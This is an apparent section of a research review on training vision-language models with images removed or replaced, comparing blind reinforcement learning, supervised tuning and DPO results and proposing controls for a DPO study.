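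### Half of the gain on geometry problems

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, compared more kinds of replacement for the image. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,288 problems from Geometry3K with the vision encoder frozen, using three random seeds per condition. The questions came with the real image, a caption that the same 3B model had written, no image, or a plain gray canvas. The base model got 17.5% of the 601 test problems right, and the table gives gains over this baseline in percentage points.

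| Input during training | Gain, tested with images | Share of the real-image gain | Gain, tested without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Caption | 17.1 | 72% | 3.7 |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% | 4.4 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% | 3.2 |

The last column matters most for interpreting image-removed DPO. Even the models trained without images needed the test images, gaining less than five points when tested without them. Training had presumably made the models better at working through geometry problems, while they used their existing visual ability to read the angles and lengths. Training without images can therefore raise scores even on a benchmark that depends heavily on images at test time.

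The gains with no image and with a gray canvas differed by 1.2 points, less than the spread between seeds. This is somewhat reassuring, since Wang and colleagues did not make clear which kind of removal they used on Bunny, and the choice may not matter much.

Better answer formatting doesn't explain the geometry gains either. The base model gave no readable answer to 104 of the problems. On the remaining 497, training with no image still produced 54% of the gain from training with real images, and training with gray canvases produced 51%.

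With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on gray canvases recovered 78% of the gain from training on real images (116 additional correct answers against 149). The 95% interval of 64% to 92% reflects only the choice of test problems, because each condition was run once. The increase from 52% with the smaller model suggests that a stronger language model gains more from training without images, but two model sizes can't establish a trend.

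### What the geometry score leaves out

Ye and colleagues then tested which visual skills had improved. They made pairs of plots that share a question but have different correct answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both plots, so it scores zero.

In one test, the plot marks a point and the model reads its value. Accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points after training with real images and by 13.8 after training with gray canvases. In another test, the question names a point and the model has to find it. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points with real images, which is indistinguishable from no change, and fell by 2.8 with gray canvases. So even training with the correct images barely taught the 3B model to find things in them.

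The mistakes were also similar. Three gray-canvas runs each failed on 45 to 51 of the 600 named-point pairs that the base model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. The runs nearly always gave the same wrong answers on these 39 pairs, and models trained with real images often gave those answers too. This pattern, which would be hard to detect from average scores, suggests that the two kinds of training shared some non-visual effects.

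This was worse after longer training with real images. After 400 steps with a trainable vision encoder, accuracy had risen from 17.5% to about 44% on the geometry benchmark but fallen from 45.5% to about 41% on the named-point pairs. These runs also differed from the shorter ones in their data and reward, so the cause is uncertain.

### Tasks that need the image

Blind training might recover so much of the gain because the text of the geometry problems contains information about the answers. To check, Ye and colleagues built a task whose answers depend entirely on the image. The image shows labelled points on a grid, and the question is always "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In one plot, the lowest point is at (−1, −1), and in a paired plot the same point is at (6, −1), so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6.

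Before training, the 7B model answered every training question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. Without the image, 133 of 46,080 answers were correct, or 0.3%. With the image, the model answered most questions correctly on some attempts but not others, so the task was learnable but not already solved.

They also trained a version with a shortcut, keeping the real image but adding to the prompt a caption written by a much larger model. The caption alone was enough to answer 58% of the questions about 8-point plots and 44.5% of those about 12-point plots. They then gave all the models the same test, on 20-point plots without captions. The figures are averages over three or four seeds after 30 training steps.

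| Training input | Correct on the test | Correct answers in training by step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.5% | – |
| Real image | 74.6% | 97–99% |
| Real image and caption | 54.5% | 97–99% |
| Gray canvas | 39.3% | 2–5% |

Training on gray canvases produced essentially none of the gain. Adding captions to the images during training cut the gain by nearly two thirds compared with the same seeds trained on images alone, although the model earned almost the same reward. This is the closest existing test of the idea that an easy text signal can stop a model from learning a harder visual one. The caption-trained model did worse than the image-only model even when it had captions at test time, so the lack of captions at test time doesn't explain its lower score.

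The gray-canvas result is less informative than it looks. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reinforce. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, a group of five contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

At $p = 0.003$, about 1.5% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, compared with about 76% for a model guessing among four options ($p = 0.25$). The gray-canvas model had almost nothing to learn from except a format reward, which it soon earned every time. Its failure confirms that the task needs the image, which was the purpose of the control, but is little evidence of what a blind model would do with steady feedback.

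The task is also very different from hallucination training. Questions about points on a grid have exact answers and almost no language prior. In a photograph of a desk, by contrast, a model can guess that there is a mouse because desks often have one, and it can be unclear which objects count as being on the desk. Ye and colleagues present the plots as a deliberate testbed and leave natural images for later work.

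### Blind tuning before normal tuning

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a different kind of test on supervised tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They added a blind stage at the start of visual instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to answer questions about images. The model first trained on the questions and answers without the images, then trained with the images as usual. They tried this on two 7-billion-parameter models with different text pre-training, and report accuracy in percent, averaged over groups of benchmarks.

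| Benchmarks | First model | With blind stage | Second model | With blind stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.9 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Reading text and charts | 21.5 | 20.8 | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Spatial and counting tasks | 46.3 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 47.3 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 39.6 |

Han and colleagues suggest that the blind stage may teach the model the format of the task, so that it can concentrate on vision in the normal stage. Alternatively, the blind stage may teach the model to answer from what it already knows, which helps on benchmarks that don't strictly require the image. The results fit the second explanation well, since the gain was largest on knowledge questions and negative on reading text and charts, where a model can hardly guess the answer.

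The overall gain was just under one point, and Han and colleagues used a single random seed. They also didn't compare against an equally long extra stage that kept the images, so some of the gain could come from additional training. Both models show the same pattern, which makes noise a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out an effect of the additional training.

They advise against making the method standard practice, because a model should notice that an image is missing rather than learn to answer anyway. The same concern applies to image-removed DPO.

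Some training methods also use text-only data by design. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Really Need Visual Instructions?*, trained on text-only instructions for solving tasks and on captioned images for perception, then combined the two abilities when the model answered questions. They report strong results on several visual reasoning benchmarks. This isn't blind training, because the model saw images, but it supports the idea that a model can learn much of the skill of answering visual questions from text.

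### What carries over to DPO

Training without images can improve answers about images in the same way in DPO, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, because the language model uses the same weights with and without an image. In the reinforcement learning runs, this transfer raised accuracy by more than ten points, which is good evidence that it can be large. Bunny's whole gain from ordinary DPO, by comparison, was within the noise.

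Text cues are also available in DPO. In reinforcement learning, they are in the question, such as answer options and familiar problem templates, and in DPO the two responses add many more. A text-only reward model predicted 85.4% of VLFeedback's labels, which suggests that blind DPO has at least as much to learn from as the blind mathematics runs did.

Many visual benchmarks also give credit for answers that need no image. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a test of three models on 42,078 questions from 12 benchmarks with the images removed, and accuracy was still 34% to 38%. Some of that is lucky guessing on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

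$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For the untrained 3B model, the uncorrected ratio was about the same on BLINK (0.83) and on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions (0.85). After the correction, the ratio was 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse, so BLINK depends on images far more than MathVerse does.

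Training without images can improve accuracy even when the ratio of blind to sighted accuracy is low. The 3B model got only 6.8% on Geometry3K without images, against 17.5% with them, and blind training still recovered half of the gain. A benchmark that needs images is a sensible choice for a DPO study, but the study would still need the blind run.

### Where DPO differs

DPO never samples an answer from the model during training. It fits a fixed set of labeled response pairs, and the labels stay the same when the image is removed. A blind DPO run therefore can't run out of feedback as the gray-canvas model did on the coordinate task. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, so the model always has something to fit, even if that means memorizing the pairs. On tasks that need the image, blind DPO would probably change a model more than blind reinforcement learning does, though not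 necessarily for the better.

The responses also carry information about the missing image, because the vision-language models that wrote the VLFeedback responses had the pictures as input. A chosen answer such as "A laptop, a red cup and a book" still reveals what was on the desk, and thousands of such answers could change what the model expects to find on desks. The reinforcement learning model trained with a gray canvas got only the question and a verdict on its own attempt. Image-removed DPO still provides some information about the images, which makes a match with ordinary DPO less surprising.

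This same difference makes the DPO comparison cleaner in one respect. The runs with and without images can use identical responses and labels, so only the image differs. In reinforcement learning, each model writes its own answers, so the two runs soon train on different ones.

Reinforcement learning and DPO also reward different things. Reinforcement learning on geometry problems can reward verifiably correct answers, and a model can improve at algebra without any picture. It's less clear what general skill a model would practise when DPO trains it to prefer one description of an unseen desk over another. It might learn to write more cautiously or to mention fewer objects, and both can improve a hallucination score. Reinforcement learning also rewards only text that the model itself writes, while DPO can widen the margin between two responses that the model would rarely produce, with little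 effect on its actual answers.

The percentages may also not carry over to DPO because the models differ. Both reinforcement learning studies trained only Qwen models, and Ye and colleagues cite work in which some Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random or incorrect rewards. Some of the blind gain may therefore come from drawing out abilities that these models already had. Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 use older language models, which may have fewer such abilities. Even among the Qwen models, the share of the gain recovered by blind training ranged from nothing on the coordinate task to more than all of it on the physics problems, so there is no typical figure to expect for DPO.

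### Controls a DPO study could copy

Most of these controls would take little compute to adapt to DPO, because it needs no sampling during training and a typical run has only about a thousand updates.

| Control in the other studies | Version for DPO |
|---|---|
| Real image, caption, no image and gray canvas, with three seeds | The same four inputs with identical pairs, plus swapped images |
| Testing every trained model with and without images | The same on MMHal-Bench and AMBER |
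| Deleting the training text in steps | Removing the question first, then matching the responses in length and style |
| Counting only gains after format is learned | Counting only gains after the average response length stops changing |
| Twin images with different correct answers | Two photographs for which the same two responses have opposite labels |
| Adding a caption as a shortcut | Adding a text cue to the twin pairs |

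Swapped images would be an addition, since none of the three blind-training studies used them.

The twin images would be the most useful control to add because they show what a real dependence on images looks like. Image-removed DPO should gain nothing because it can't fit pairs whose labels reverse between photographs, such as the desk with a book and the desk with a mouse. If ordinary DPO does gain, the loss can teach the model to use images when text isn't enough. If it also gains nothing, text cues can't explain the failure, and the model may be unable to distinguish the photographs. The experimenters could check for this in advance, much as Ye and colleagues did, by confirming that the starting model ranks some of the pairs correctly when given the image.

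They could then repeat the run with the same images, questions and labels but add a cue to the text, for example by making the chosen answer slightly longer in 80% of the pairs. If the model then learned less from the photographs, this would be direct evidence that text signals crowd out visual ones in DPO. So far, that claim rests on theory and on results from other kinds of training.

Whether this control is worth running depends on the size of the ordinary gain. Ye and colleagues' 7B model gained 24.8 points on 601 problems, but the 95% interval on the share recovered by blind training was 28 points wide. Ko and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5-7B run without captions improved by a similar amount, 25.3 points, on the 300 responses of Object HalBench. With half as many items, the interval would be about 40 points wide if the scores behave similarly. That is narrow enough to distinguish a share of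 90% from 30%, but not from 70%. Bunny's gain on MMHal-Bench could be zero, so a share calculated by dividing by it would be nearly meaningless.
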